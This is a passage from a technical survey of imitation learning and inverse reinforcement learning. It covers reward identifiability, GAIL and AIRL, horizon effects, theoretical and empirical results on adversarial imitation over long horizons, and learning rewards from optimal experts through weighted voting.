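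The right side is the log loss of behavior cloning, so the method fits the expert's choices as cloning does, except that the fitted policy must be soft-optimal for some reward in $\mathcal R$. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, derives the same identity for discounted rewards.

If $\mathcal R$ contains every reward, assuming that the expert is soft-optimal for some reward in $\mathcal R$ excludes almost no policies. Any policy that gives every action positive probability is soft-optimal for the reward $r_h(s,a)=\log\pi_h(a\mid s)$. Maximizing the likelihood of the recorded actions over all such rewards is therefore the same as log-loss cloning. The assumption improves the fit only when $\mathcal R$ is restricted to a smaller class of rewards.

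### Which rewards an optimal expert allows

The set of rewards under which a given expert is optimal has an exact description. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend a result by Metelli and colleagues that, for a finite horizon, takes the form

$$r_h(s,a)=V_h(s)-\mathbb E\big[V_{h+1}(s')\mid s,a\big]-\zeta_h(s,a).$$

Here $V$ can be any function of the step and state that is zero after the last step. The penalty $\zeta$ is zero for actions the expert takes and can be any non-negative number for all other actions. Every choice of $V$ and $\zeta$ gives a reward under which the expert is optimal, and every such reward has this form.

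In a town with 12 states and two actions, a reward consists of 24 numbers per step. For a deterministic expert, the formula leaves 12 values and 12 penalties to choose, which is also 24 numbers. So even knowing an optimal driver's complete policy doesn't determine any of the reward numbers. The learner can infer only that, in each state, the action the driver doesn't take is no better than the one the driver takes. Where the recordings don't show what the driver does, the learner can't infer even that.

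Part of this freedom is harmless. Suppose the reward gains a bonus of 10 for entering a district and a penalty of 10 for leaving it or ending the day there. Every route's total changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Such adjustments, called potential-based shaping, make it impossible to identify the reward, but they don't affect the imitation gap in the town where the learner was trained.

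An optimal driver's choices don't reveal the size of the penalties. If the driver never takes the center road, it could be worth 0.001 less than the others or a whole unit less. A soft-optimal driver's mistakes can reveal the size, because the driver takes a worse road less often by a factor that depends on the difference in value. The noisy driver with $\beta=5$ takes the center road about 7.4 times less often than the north road, which corresponds to a difference in value of 0.4. Kang restates a result from econometrics that a soft-optimal expert's policy determines the reward up to shaping, given the transitions and the discount factor. In the small town, that leaves 12 free numbers per step instead of 24.

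Shaping that was harmless in the original environment can lead to the wrong behavior when the environment changes, as Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) show in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For example, a method might learn to reward turning left at a junction because that leads toward the depot. If roadworks later reroute the left turn away from the depot, a car trained on the learned reward still turns left.

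### What GAIL and AIRL return

GAIL, introduced by Ho and Ermon, applies the template to all rewards, with a penalty on extreme ones. They show that without the penalty, inverse reinforcement learning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning reproduces the expert's occupancy measure exactly. Exact matching would be a mistake on real data, because most state-action pairs never appear in a finite set of recordings and the learner would be forbidden from ever visiting them.

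The penalty that Ho and Ermon chose leads to a contest between the policy and a discriminator $D$, a classifier that outputs the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. Without the entropy bonus, the objective is

$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi^E}}\big[\log D(s,a)\big]+\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\big[\log(1-D(s,a))\big].$$

For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is

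$$D^*(s,a)=\frac{d^{\pi^E}(s,a)}{d^{\pi^E}(s,a)+d^{\pi}(s,a)}.$$

Substituting the optimal discriminator back into the objective gives twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures, minus a constant. This divergence is zero only when the two measures are equal. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) gives the full objective as this divergence minus a multiple of the policy's entropy.

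If the noisy driver is the expert and the learner starts by choosing among the three roads at random, the best discriminator outputs about 0.58 for the north and south roads and 0.16 for the center road. The learner therefore moves away from the center road. Once it matches the driver, the output is 0.5 for every road. The discriminator then no longer shows which road is worse, so it can't serve as a reward, as Fu and colleagues point out, and GAIL returns only a policy.

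AIRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced, is designed to return a reward as well. It builds the learner's own action probabilities into the discriminator:

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The function $g$ is meant to become the reward and $h$ to absorb the shaping. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, multiplies a reward's weight once for each further step into the future. The discriminator trains on the same classification task as GAIL's. The policy trains on the reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which equals $f-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, so it maximizes $f$ plus an entropy bonus.

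When the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator again outputs 0.5 everywhere. In AIRL this requires $e^{f}=\pi^E(a\mid s)$, so $f$ is the logarithm of the expert's action probability. For the noisy driver, $f$ is −0.76 for the north and south roads and −2.76 for the center road. The difference of 2 equals $\beta=5$ times 0.4, the amount by which the center road is worse. Unlike GAIL's discriminator, $f$ still contains this difference at the end of training.

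Kang stresses that $f$ then contains nothing beyond the expert's choice probabilities, which a learner could also estimate directly from the data. Splitting it into a reward and a shaping term is a separate step. Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant, but only under special conditions, and Kang shows why each is necessary:

- The true reward and $g$ must depend only on the state. If $g$ may also depend on the action, then for any choice of $h$ some $g$ gives the same $f$.
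- The transitions must be deterministic. If the same turn sometimes leads to a fast road and sometimes to a slow one, $f$ generally changes with the outcome, but the driver's probability of turning does not.
- The town must be connected in a particular sense. Two states count as linked if the car can reach both in one step from the same place, and chains of such links must join all the states. Otherwise $h$ can be off by a different constant in each part of town.
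- Training must reach an exact match with the expert.

Some later variants replace $h(s')$ with its average under a learned model of the transitions. According to Kang, this lets $f$ fit an environment with random transitions, but it doesn't by itself identify the reward. The transitions must also be varied enough to rule out every other choice of $h$.

The first condition often fails in practice. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) formulates AIRL with a reward that depends on both state and action, and uses a state-only reward when the true reward depends only on state. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) uses the state-action version throughout, because the state-only version needs the actual next state, which many offline or partially observed problems don't provide.

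### Does AIRL exploit the expert's optimality?

Rajaraman and colleagues wrote in 2021 that GAIL corresponds to the template with recorded frequencies, whereas AIRL corresponds to using the information that the expert is optimal. They expected algorithms that use this information to perform significantly better over long horizons. They made these claims in a single sentence in a list of contributions, with no derivation.

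The correspondence holds well for GAIL. GAIL allows any reward function, compares the learner's frequencies with the recorded ones, and makes no assumption about how good the expert is. Its divergence differs from the one that bounded rewards produce, but both are zero only when the occupancy measures match.

For AIRL, the correspondence is much weaker. AIRL assumes a soft-optimal expert, whereas the 2021 theorems assume a strictly optimal one. A deterministic optimal driver doesn't fit AIRL's model, since $f$ would have to be minus infinity for every action the driver never takes. More importantly, if the reward may depend on the action, every policy that gives each action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward. The assumption then rules out none of these policies, and AIRL's policy, like GAIL's, matches the expert's occupancy measure. The algorithms in the 2021 proofs also pool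 the expert's choices across steps or mix policies, which AIRL doesn't do.

In the noisy driver example, AIRL does not make full use of the assumption. A learner that did would infer that the center road is worse, drop the entropy bonus and never go there, beating the driver by 0.025. A perfectly trained AIRL policy still takes the center road 6% of the time. This is consistent with the experiments by Fu and colleagues, in which AIRL performed about as well as GAIL when the environment stayed the same and much better only when it changed.

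The state-only version comes closer to using optimality. With deterministic transitions, a soft-optimal driver's preference between two streets depends only on the value of being on each one. Suppose two junctions lead to the same pair of streets, and the recordings cover only the first junction. A cloned policy with a separate entry for each state has no information about the second. State-only AIRL predicts the same preference there, because $h$ gives each street the same score from either junction. The assumption does fill in missing behavior here, but the prediction fails if the true reward depends on the action, for instance if one of the turns at the second junction is illegal.

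The table arranges the methods by their assumptions. The last row shows the version of the template that would make full use of the strict optimality assumption.

| Method | Candidate rewards | Assumption about the expert | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship learning | weighted features, weights of either sign | none | policy |
| Game-theoretic version | weighted features, non-negative weights | none | policy, possibly better than the expert |
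| Maximum-margin planning | weighted features | optimal by a margin, with a penalty for violations | reward |
| Maximum-entropy method | any chosen class | soft-optimal | reward |
| GAIL | all, with a penalty on extreme ones | none | policy |
| AIRL | a learned reward plus shaping | soft-optimal | policy and reward |
| Template with compatible rewards only | those under which the expert is optimal | strictly optimal | policy |

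### The horizon inside the method

Whether an expert is optimal for a reward depends on the horizon. A detour to refuel is sensible for a driver planning the whole day but a mistake for one looking only ten minutes ahead. An inverse method therefore has to assume a horizon or discount factor to work out which policies are optimal. Xu and colleagues found that a shorter horizon than the expert's can give better results, although the expert's own is the obvious choice.

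A long horizon allows more explanations of the same behavior. If the driver turns east at a junction, a method with a one-step horizon must place the reward on the next street. With a hundred-step horizon, the reward could be almost anywhere to the east, and each possible location implies different behavior on streets missing from the recordings. When there are few recordings, the method can easily infer the wrong location.

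Xu and colleagues express this by counting the policies that are optimal for some reward at a given discount factor. They prove that this set never shrinks as the discount factor rises. The set contains one policy when the discount factor is zero and, under some conditions, at least $(|A|-1)^{|S|-1}|S|$ policies when it is near 1. With 100 states and four actions, this lower bound is about $10^{49}$.

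The number of policies that can be optimal depends on which rewards are allowed. At a discount factor of zero, only the immediate reward matters, so there is a single optimal policy only if all candidate rewards favor the same action in each state. If the rewards can favor any action in each state, every deterministic policy is optimal for a reward that favors its actions, whatever the discount factor. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that with arbitrary rewards any policy could count as optimal. A short horizon therefore limits what the method can infer only if the set of rewards is also limited.

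They also bound the loss in value from using a discount factor $\hat\gamma$ when the expert's is $\gamma_0$. Let $\Pi_{\hat\gamma}$ be the set of policies that can be optimal at $\hat\gamma$, and let $N$ here be the number of recorded state-action pairs. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac{2}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{2\delta}}\;+\;\frac{\gamma_0-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}.$$

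The first term is the error in the estimated reward, which grows with $\hat\gamma$. The second is the loss from planning over too short a horizon, which disappears as $\hat\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_0$. An intermediate value may therefore be best. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, because the bound is too loose to identify the best value and the proof is inconsistent. With 100 states, 100 recorded pairs, $\gamma_0=0.99$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is at least 127 at $\hat\gamma=0.9$, although no policy can lose more than 100. In the main text, the error in the estimated reward shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, but the threshold derived in the appendix grows like $\sqrt N$.

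Xu and colleagues tested two inverse methods on four kinds of task, each with a true discount factor of 0.99. One method uses linear programming to find a reward that makes the recorded actions optimal, and the other is a maximum-entropy method. Two of the tasks are grids with rewards only at randomly placed goals, one with 100 states and four goals and the other with 225 states and six goals. In the other two, the reward is a function of nearby objects, linear in one task and nonlinear in the other. They generated 10 random environments for each kind of task and counted the states in which the learned policy and the expert chose different actions.

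In all four tasks, both methods made the fewest errors at a discount factor below 0.99, regardless of the amount of data. With few demonstrations, the number of errors first fell as the discount factor rose, then climbed sharply. To choose a discount factor without knowing the best value in advance, Xu and colleagues drew 20 candidates between 0 and 0.99, trained on 80% of the recorded pairs and kept the candidate with the fewest errors on the remaining 20%. The resulting policies made fewer errors than those trained with the true discount factor, and almost as few as the best policy the data allowed.

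With the fewest demonstrations, the best discount factor was high, meaning a long horizon. It dropped sharply as demonstrations were added, then gradually rose again. Xu and colleagues suggest that with almost no demonstrations, the method needs a long horizon to infer anything about states it hasn't seen, and that overfitting becomes the main problem only at moderate amounts of data.

The expert in these experiments is exactly optimal for a discount factor of 0.99. A method that uses a lower discount factor therefore makes a false assumption about the expert, yet it copies the expert more accurately. However, the error count measures disagreement with the expert, not lost reward, so it also penalizes a policy for choosing a different but equally good action.

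## Why adversarial imitation can hold up over long horizons

Adversarial imitation has worked well in practice on long tasks, although GAIL, its best-known example, assumes nothing about how good the expert is. In 2016, Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on simulated locomotion, where a program moves the joints of a walking or hopping body for 1,000 steps. With a single expert trajectory, adversarial methods nearly matched the expert, whereas behavior cloning did not. The experts were good at these tasks, so their optimality might explain why errors didn't compound.

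### A thousand steps from one demonstration

Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, repeated the comparison on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to jump forward without falling. Their adversarial method, TV-AIL, picks the policy whose occupancy measure is closest to the recorded frequencies:

$$\min_\pi\;\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a}\big|d_h^\pi(s,a)-\hat d_h(s,a)\big|.$$

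Here $\hat d_h(s,a)$ is the fraction of recordings with state $s$ and action $a$ at step $h$. GAIL has the same aim but measures the distance differently. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the imitation gap after one demonstration, over five runs.

| Horizon | Behavior cloning | TV-AIL |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 ± 6 | 16 ± 15 |
| 500 | 571 ± 254 | −6 ± 22 |
| 1,000 | 2,543 ± 139 | 33 ± 36 |
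| 2,000 | 6,241 ± 116 | −32 ± 119 |

At 100 steps, behavioral cloning does at least as well as TV-AIL. Doubling the horizon from 500 to 1,000 steps more than quadruples behavioral cloning's gap, while TV-AIL's gap shows no trend. Even with nine more demonstrations, behavioral cloning still has a gap of 1,397 at 1,000 steps.

Training a clone on far more data may not bring it up to the expert's level either. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) trained clones on a board game in which the player moves a peg to hit a ball. As the data grew from 80,000 to 5 million time steps, the clones got steadily better at predicting the expert's actions on new expert data, but they stayed about 0.015 goals per episode behind the expert. After collisions, a clone trained on human play drifted to the walls, where the human players never went. That pattern fits compounding error, but the network was small and may also have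 been unable to represent the expert's policy.

On Hopper, both learners had demonstrations from the same expert, so the expert's quality can't explain the difference between them unless the adversarial learner exploits that quality in a way the clone does not.

### What the standard analysis leaves unexplained

The usual guarantee for adversarial imitation follows from the triangle inequality. If each step pays at most 1, the imitation gap is at most the total difference between the expert's and the learner's occupancy measures. TV-AIL fits the recorded frequencies at least as well as the expert's own policy does, so

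$$J(\pi^E)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a}\big|d_h^{\pi^E}(s,a)-\hat d_h(s,a)\big|.$$

For a deterministic expert, the sampling error at each step is of order $\sqrt{|S|/N}$, so the total gap is of order $H\sqrt{|S|/N}$. This bound is linear in the horizon, whereas cloning's is quadratic. But it shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$, and it is uninformative until $N$ exceeds the number of states, because the gap can never be larger than $H$. Ignoring constants, guaranteeing a loss of at most 10% of the reward requires 100 demonstrations per state. MIMIC-MD's better rate also needs many demonstrations.

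The bound holds for any deterministic expert, good or bad. Its weakness is that it adds up the errors from each step separately, as if the learner could infer nothing about the other steps from an error at one of them.

### How later steps correct earlier ones

Xu and colleagues looked for a feature of locomotion that links one step to the next, and chose falling. A hopping robot that makes a wrong move falls over and earns no further reward. They modeled this with a class of small tasks that includes the ditch task from the offline lower bound. The good states are junctions, where the expert's turn earns a reward of 1 and may lead to any junction at the next step. The bad states are ditches, and any turn other than the expert's puts the car in one for the rest of the episode.

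A two-step drive shows how matching keeps the learner out of the ditch. The drive starts at junction A or B with equal probability, and each correct turn leads to A or B with equal probability. The learner has two recordings. Both start at A, and at step 2 one is at A and the other is at B, so neither shows what to do at B on step 1.

A cloned policy picks an action at random at B. It starts there half the time and picks the wrong action in half of those cases, losing both rewards, so the expected gap is $0.25\times2=0.5$.

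TV-AIL knows the transitions, so it can work out where each guess leads. Let $\beta$ be the probability that it makes the correct turn at B on step 1. The mismatch on step 1 is 1 whatever $\beta$ is, because the learner is at B half the time and the recordings never are. On step 2, the car is at A and at B with probability $0.25(1+\beta)$ each, compared with 0.5 in the recordings, and in the ditch with probability $0.5(1-\beta)$, compared with zero. The total mismatch is

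$$1+2\,\big|0.25(1+\beta)-0.5\big|+0.5(1-\beta)=2-\beta.$$

| $\beta$ | Chance of the ditch on step 2 | Mismatch on step 1 | Mismatch on step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The best fit is $\beta=1$, so TV-AIL makes the correct turn at a junction where it has never seen the expert, and its gap is zero.

The proof for longer drives works backward from the second-to-last step. Suppose the learner makes the correct turn at every later step except the last. Moving some probability from a wrong turn to the correct one at the current step can't worsen the fit at that step, because the recordings contain no wrong turns. At later steps, the change moves some drives out of the ditch, where there are no recorded drives, and spreads them over all the junctions. Because the recorded drives are always on the road, at least one junction has fewer learner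 drives than recorded ones whenever some learner drives are in the ditch. Some of the drives moved out of the ditch go to that junction, which improves the fit. Every policy with the best fit therefore makes the correct turn at every junction on every step except the last.

On the last step, no later state reveals a mistake. At an unrecorded junction, every turn fits the data equally badly, and the learner may choose wrongly. This can cost at most the reward of one step, so the imitation gap is at most of order

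$$\min\left\{1,\;\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{N}}\right\},$$

however long the drive.

Xu and colleagues checked this on a task with 19 good states, one bad state and two actions. With one demonstration and 1,000 steps, the clone's gap was 998.9 out of 1,000. At each step, the demonstration shows the correct action in only one of the 19 good states, and the clone picks at random in the others. It should therefore survive each step with probability 10/19 and collect about 1.1 in total, which matches the measured gap. TV-AIL's gap was 0.71, and it stayed between 0.69 and 0.71 as the horizon grew from 100 to 2,000. The sampling error at 1,000 steps was 1,895, so the standard analysis would allow a gap of twice that, or 3,790, which is almost four times the largest possible reward.

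Cloning has the better guarantee once $N$ exceeds about $|S|H^4$, but by then both gaps are below $1/H^2$ and hardly matter.

The proof assumes that the learner finds the best fit exactly, but in practice it follows gradients on an objective that may not be convex. Xu and colleagues therefore bound the effect of an imperfect fit. If the total mismatch is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible, the gap grows by at most order $8\varepsilon/c$, where $c$ is the learner's smallest probability of getting from any junction, after a correct turn, to any other junction at any later step. In their experiments, $\varepsilon/c$ was about 0.43 at every horizon, which makes the extra term about 3.4. This is loose compared with a measured gap of 0.71, but it doesn't grow with the length of the task.

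### The same expert on separate roads

Xu and colleagues also give tasks on which TV-AIL's gap does grow with the horizon. In these tasks, as in the snow task, the car stays in its starting state all day whatever it does. In each state, one action earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing, and the expert always takes the rewarded action.

Suppose there are two equally likely starting states, and 4 of 10 recordings begin in the first and 6 in the second. The recordings show the correct action in both states, so a clone makes no mistakes. TV-AIL instead compares how often the policy and the recordings take each action in each state. A policy that always acts correctly has frequencies of 0.5 and 0.5 for the correct actions in the two states, while the recorded frequencies are 0.4 and 0.6, so the mismatch is 0.2 per step. A policy that acts correctly only 80% of the time in the first state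 matches the recorded 0.4 exactly, but its wrong actions add 0.1 to the mismatch and the second state adds another 0.1. The total is again 0.2, so TV-AIL rates the two policies equally, even though the second loses 0.1 per step, or 10 over 100 steps.

Wrong actions don't change where the car goes, so matching later states can't correct the mistake. Matching the expert over a whole day is therefore $H$ separate one-step problems. If TV-AIL breaks ties at random, its worst-case gap on these tasks is at least of order $\min\{H,\,H\sqrt{|S|/N}\}$, so the standard bound has the right order here.

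Li and colleagues note that this lower bound applies only to TV-AIL. A method that first copies the recorded actions, like MIMIC-MD, would not make the mistake in the example, but the lower bound of order $H/N$ from the snow task would still apply to it.

### What the expert has to get right

In both families of tasks, the expert is deterministic and optimal, and earns the maximum reward of $H$. TV-AIL's gap is at most about 1 at any horizon in one family, but can grow in proportion to the horizon in the other. This difference comes from the transitions, so the expert's optimality alone doesn't explain why TV-AIL succeeds on long tasks.

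Expert optimality isn't necessary either. The backward argument uses the transitions and the recordings but never the reward. Suppose the "ditch" is a private road that gives a reward of 1 per step, and the junctions give none. A driver who never takes the private road then earns the lowest possible total reward. TV-AIL still copies this driver at every step except the last, and the imitation gap is still at most 1.

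The argument requires an expert who avoids states that nobody can leave, but the expert need not be optimal. Optimality probably looks like the explanation because an optimal expert will avoid those states if they are bad. A mediocre driver who never ends up in a ditch is just as useful. If the driver instead ends up in a ditch on half of all days, the learner that best matches this behavior will also end up there about half the time, and the later steps will no longer show which turn was the mistake.

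Optimality matters a little more when several turns keep the car on the road. Xu and colleagues write that their analysis extends to an expert who chooses among such turns at random, as long as the reward depends only on the state. The learner may then choose among them in different proportions, but this doesn't lower its total reward because the turns all receive the same reward.

None of this relies on knowing that the expert is optimal. TV-AIL's objective covers every bounded reward, and the algorithm would run the same way on recordings from a bad driver. It does require knowing the environment well enough to predict that a wrong turn leads to the ditch.

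### Learning the environment as well

The learner in Hopper did not know the transitions in advance and had to explore. *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this case for large tasks, where neural networks or other function classes represent the reward and the action values. Its algorithm, OPT-AIL, alternates between two updates for $K$ rounds. It first adjusts the reward $r^k$ to favor the expert over the learner's policies so far. It then fits action values for that reward to all the trajectories it has collected, with a bonus for optimistic values to encourage exploration, and acts greedily on them. After the last round, it returns one of the $K$ policies at random.

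The proof splits the imitation gap under the true reward $r^*$ into two averages:

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\Big[\big(J_{r^*}(\pi^E)-J_{r^*}(\pi^k)\big)-\big(J_{r^k}(\pi^E)-J_{r^k}(\pi^k)\big)\Big]\;+\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\big(J_{r^k}(\pi^E)-J_{r^k}(\pi^k)\big).$$

The first term is small if the learned rewards expose the learner's shortfall about as well as the true reward would, which requires the reward class to contain the true reward. The second term is small if each policy is nearly optimal for its learned reward, since the expert can't do better than the optimal policy under that reward. So the learner has to be nearly optimal for the learned rewards, but the expert doesn't have to be optimal for any reward.

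OPT-AIL needs on the order of $H^2\log|\mathcal R|/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations for a gap of $\varepsilon$, if $|\mathcal R|$ measures the size of the reward class at a single step. With $H=1{,}000$ and $\log|\mathcal R|=10$, a gap of 1% of the maximum reward takes about 100,000 demonstrations. The theorem covers realistic function classes, but as in the standard analysis, its bound on the gap grows linearly with $H$ and shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ demonstrations, so it does not explain success with one demonstration.

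Li and colleagues' method, MB-AIL, has a bound on the number of demonstrations that shrinks as the variance of the expert's total reward falls. The method keeps every transition model that fits the data almost as well as the best one, and plans with whichever gives the highest expected total reward under the current reward function. The bound also has a term of order $\log|\mathcal R|/\varepsilon$, which remains when the variance is zero. With the total reward scaled to at most 1, the same 1% gap takes about 26,000 demonstrations at the largest possible variance (0.25) and 1,000 at zero variance. The horizon is absent from the bound only because the gap is expressed as a share of the maximum reward. With dense reward, that maximum grows in proportion to the horizon, so a fixed share of it does too, unlike the gap in the ditch tasks, which is at most 1.

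Variance is low whenever results are consistent, so even a consistently mediocre driver has low variance. This variance includes randomness in the environment, so MB-AIL falls back to the slow rate when the environment is random. Cloning keeps its fast rate in that case if the expert is deterministic.

Li and colleagues compared four methods on simulated locomotion, giving each 64 expert trajectories and averaging over three runs. The table shows total reward.

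| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 |

Every adversarial method beat behavioral cloning on every task, but on Humanoid, GAIL reached only 27% of the expert's reward while MB-AIL reached 99%. Both used the same demonstrations from the same expert, so a difference that large must come from how the methods learn and plan. MB-AIL also reached its best performance in fewer environment steps than OPT-AIL, about 60,000 versus 210,000 on Hopper and 90,000 versus 220,000 on Humanoid. These experiments used 64 trajectories, so they don't test learning from a single demonstration.

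Li and colleagues also varied the size of the networks on Walker2d. Halving the width of the reward network barely changed the result, but cutting the policy network from 1,024 to 256 units per layer reduced the total reward from 4,170 to 705. They take this as evidence that the reward is simpler than the policy.

### What soft optimality adds

One recent adversarial method does make an assumption about how good the expert is. In *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from the known problem that training a policy to clone the expert before adversarial imitation rarely helps, because the policy gets worse as soon as adversarial training begins. They trace this to the reward, which still starts out random and pulls the policy away from what it has learned.

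Their remedy relies on a soft-optimal expert, for whom the logarithm of the action probabilities equals the true reward plus shaping, as in AIRL. The clone approximates those probabilities, so its log-probabilities can serve as the initial reward. The resulting algorithm, CoPT-AIL, has an imitation gap of at most order

$$\frac{C|S||A|H^2}{KN}+\sqrt{\frac{|S||A|H^4}{KN}}+H\sqrt{\frac{|S||A|}{N}},$$

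leaving out logarithms, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $K$ the number of training rounds. More rounds shrink the first two terms but not the last, which is the standard slow rate again. In this bound, the assumption about the expert reduces the amount of training but not the number of demonstrations needed in the long run.

The constant $C$ is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the clone visits a state to how often the expert does. If the clone often ends up in a state the expert almost never visits, such as a ditch, $C$ is very large, so the guarantee is weakest when errors compound most.

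In experiments on eight simulated control tasks, CoPT-AIL learned much faster than earlier adversarial methods on four, including two hopping tasks, and at least as fast on the others. Pretraining only the policy gave little improvement over no pretraining. The experts came from a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and were not guaranteed to be soft-optimal, so the initial reward can evidently help even when that assumption holds only roughly.

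A fast rate in $N$ is possible without any assumption about the expert if the target is easier. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) penalize large rewards and policies far from a reference policy. They prove a rate of order $1/K+1/N$ for a gap that includes these penalties, even when the expert randomizes, but caution that the rate doesn't carry over to the ordinary imitation gap.

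All of these guarantees depend on the learner exploring well enough, and on some long tasks it doesn't. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes navigation tasks on which a version of GAIL failed because the learner rarely reached the later stages. The critic can only give useful feedback about places the learner visits, so the learner had to find the whole route before the critic could help with the end of it. Hopper is easier because a robot that falls on its third step has already reached the state that shows its mistake.

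## Modeling the reward instead of the expert's policy

Most imitation learners try to reproduce what the expert does, which can be much harder than doing the task well. For example, there are several standard proofs that the square root of 2 is irrational, and each can be worded in many ways. A mathematician may have a favorite proof and favorite phrases, but a program can ignore these habits if it learns what makes a proof correct.

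If the expert is optimal, a learner can model the reward from the expert's recordings. For example, if a mathematician never makes a mistake, every recorded proof is correct, so the recordings contain information about the reward.

### Small reward classes and small policy classes

Joshi and colleagues study this idea in one-step problems. A state is a question $x$, an action is a complete answer $y$, and the reward $r(x,y)$ lies between 0 and 1. They compare two assumptions that limit how much the learner has to learn. The first is that the expert's policy belongs to a known class $\Pi$, while the reward can be anything. Guarantees for log-loss behavior cloning rely on this assumption. The second is that the true reward belongs to a known class $\mathcal R$, while the expert can behave in any way.

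The relevant quantity is the logarithm of the class's size, which is roughly the number of adjustable parameters. If the class contains every reward that a neural network with a million 32-bit parameters can represent, then $\log_2|\mathcal R|$ is at most 32 million.

For an arbitrary expert, neither assumption implies the other. For an optimal expert, the reward assumption is weaker, because a learner can turn any policy class into a reward class that is no larger. For each policy $\pi$ in $\Pi$, define an artificial reward

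$$r_\pi(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\pi(y\mid x)>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If a learner earns at least $1-\varepsilon$ under the artificial reward $r_\pi$ of the expert's policy $\pi$, then with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ it gives an answer that the expert might have given. The expert is optimal, so every such answer earns the highest possible true reward. The other answers each lose at most 1, so the learner's true imitation gap is at most $\varepsilon$. Any method that works for small reward classes therefore also works for small policy classes. The argument fails if the expert sometimes makes mistakes, because $r_\pi$ assigns those mistakes the maximum reward.

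A reward class can be small even when the corresponding policy class is large. Suppose there are 100 questions with 10 correct answers each, and the learner already knows which answers are correct, so the reward class has one member and $\log|\mathcal R|=0$. An optimal expert might use any nonempty subset of the correct answers to each question. Even if we count only experts who choose uniformly from their subsets, there are $(2^{10}-1)^{100}$ possible policies, or about $10^{301}$, and $\log|\Pi|$ is about 693. A learner that models the reward needs no demonstrations in this example, but it would have to see the expert answer every question to reproduce the expert's choices.

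### Why the likeliest policy can be wrong

Log-loss cloning selects the policy that makes the demonstrations most likely, so it needs a class of policies to search. Joshi and colleagues derive such a class from $\mathcal R$ in two natural ways and show that cloning can fail with either class.

The larger class contains every policy that gives only correct answers according to some reward in $\mathcal R$. Suppose each question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and $\mathcal R$ contains two rewards. Under the true reward, only 0 is correct, so an optimal expert always answers 0. Under the other reward, both answers are correct, so the class includes a policy that answers 0 on every recorded question and 1 on every new one. This policy maximizes the likelihood of the recordings, but with 1,000 recordings and 100,000 equally likely questions, it is right at most 1% of the time.

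That failure depends on how the learner breaks a tie. The smaller class removes the tie by including one policy per reward, which chooses uniformly among the answers that the reward marks correct. Consider a single question with 200 possible answers. One answer, $y^*$, is correct under both candidate rewards. Reward $r_1$ also accepts 99 others, and $r_2$ accepts the remaining 100. The true reward is $r_2$, and the expert always answers $y^*$. The probabilities of $N$ recordings under the two policies are

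$$\Big(\frac{1}{100}\Big)^{N}\ \text{for } r_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Big(\frac{1}{101}\Big)^{N}\ \text{for } r_2.$$

Cloning picks the policy for $r_1$ because that policy spreads its probability over one fewer answer. The policy chooses the correct answer, $y^*$, only 1% of the time, and more recordings strengthen cloning's preference for this policy.

The expert's policy is not in this class, so the usual guarantee for cloning doesn't apply. Adding the policy "always answer $y^*$" would solve the problem. A large language model can represent far more than uniform choices, so the example doesn't show that cloning fails for such a model. The example is evidence that likelihood is a poor way to choose between rewards, since it favors whichever reward accepts fewer answers.

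### Letting the rewards vote

A learner can do well in both examples by giving the answer that is correct under the largest number of plausible rewards. That answer is 0 in the first example and $y^*$ in the second. But a plain majority vote among the rewards that fit the recordings learns slowly. Joshi and colleagues construct a class of a million rewards on which majority vote makes almost half a million mistakes.

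Their own learner weights the votes. For rewards that mark each answer as right or wrong, and an expert who is always right, it works as follows:

1. Give every reward in $\mathcal R$ a weight of 1.
2. For the next question, give the answer with the largest total weight of rewards that accept it.
3. Look at the expert's answer, and set the weight of every reward that rejects it to zero.
4. Double the weight of every remaining reward that rejects the learner's own answer.

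The doubling increases the weight of a reward whose preferred answers keep losing the vote, until those answers win. It may look unjustified because the learner gets no feedback on whether its own answer was right.

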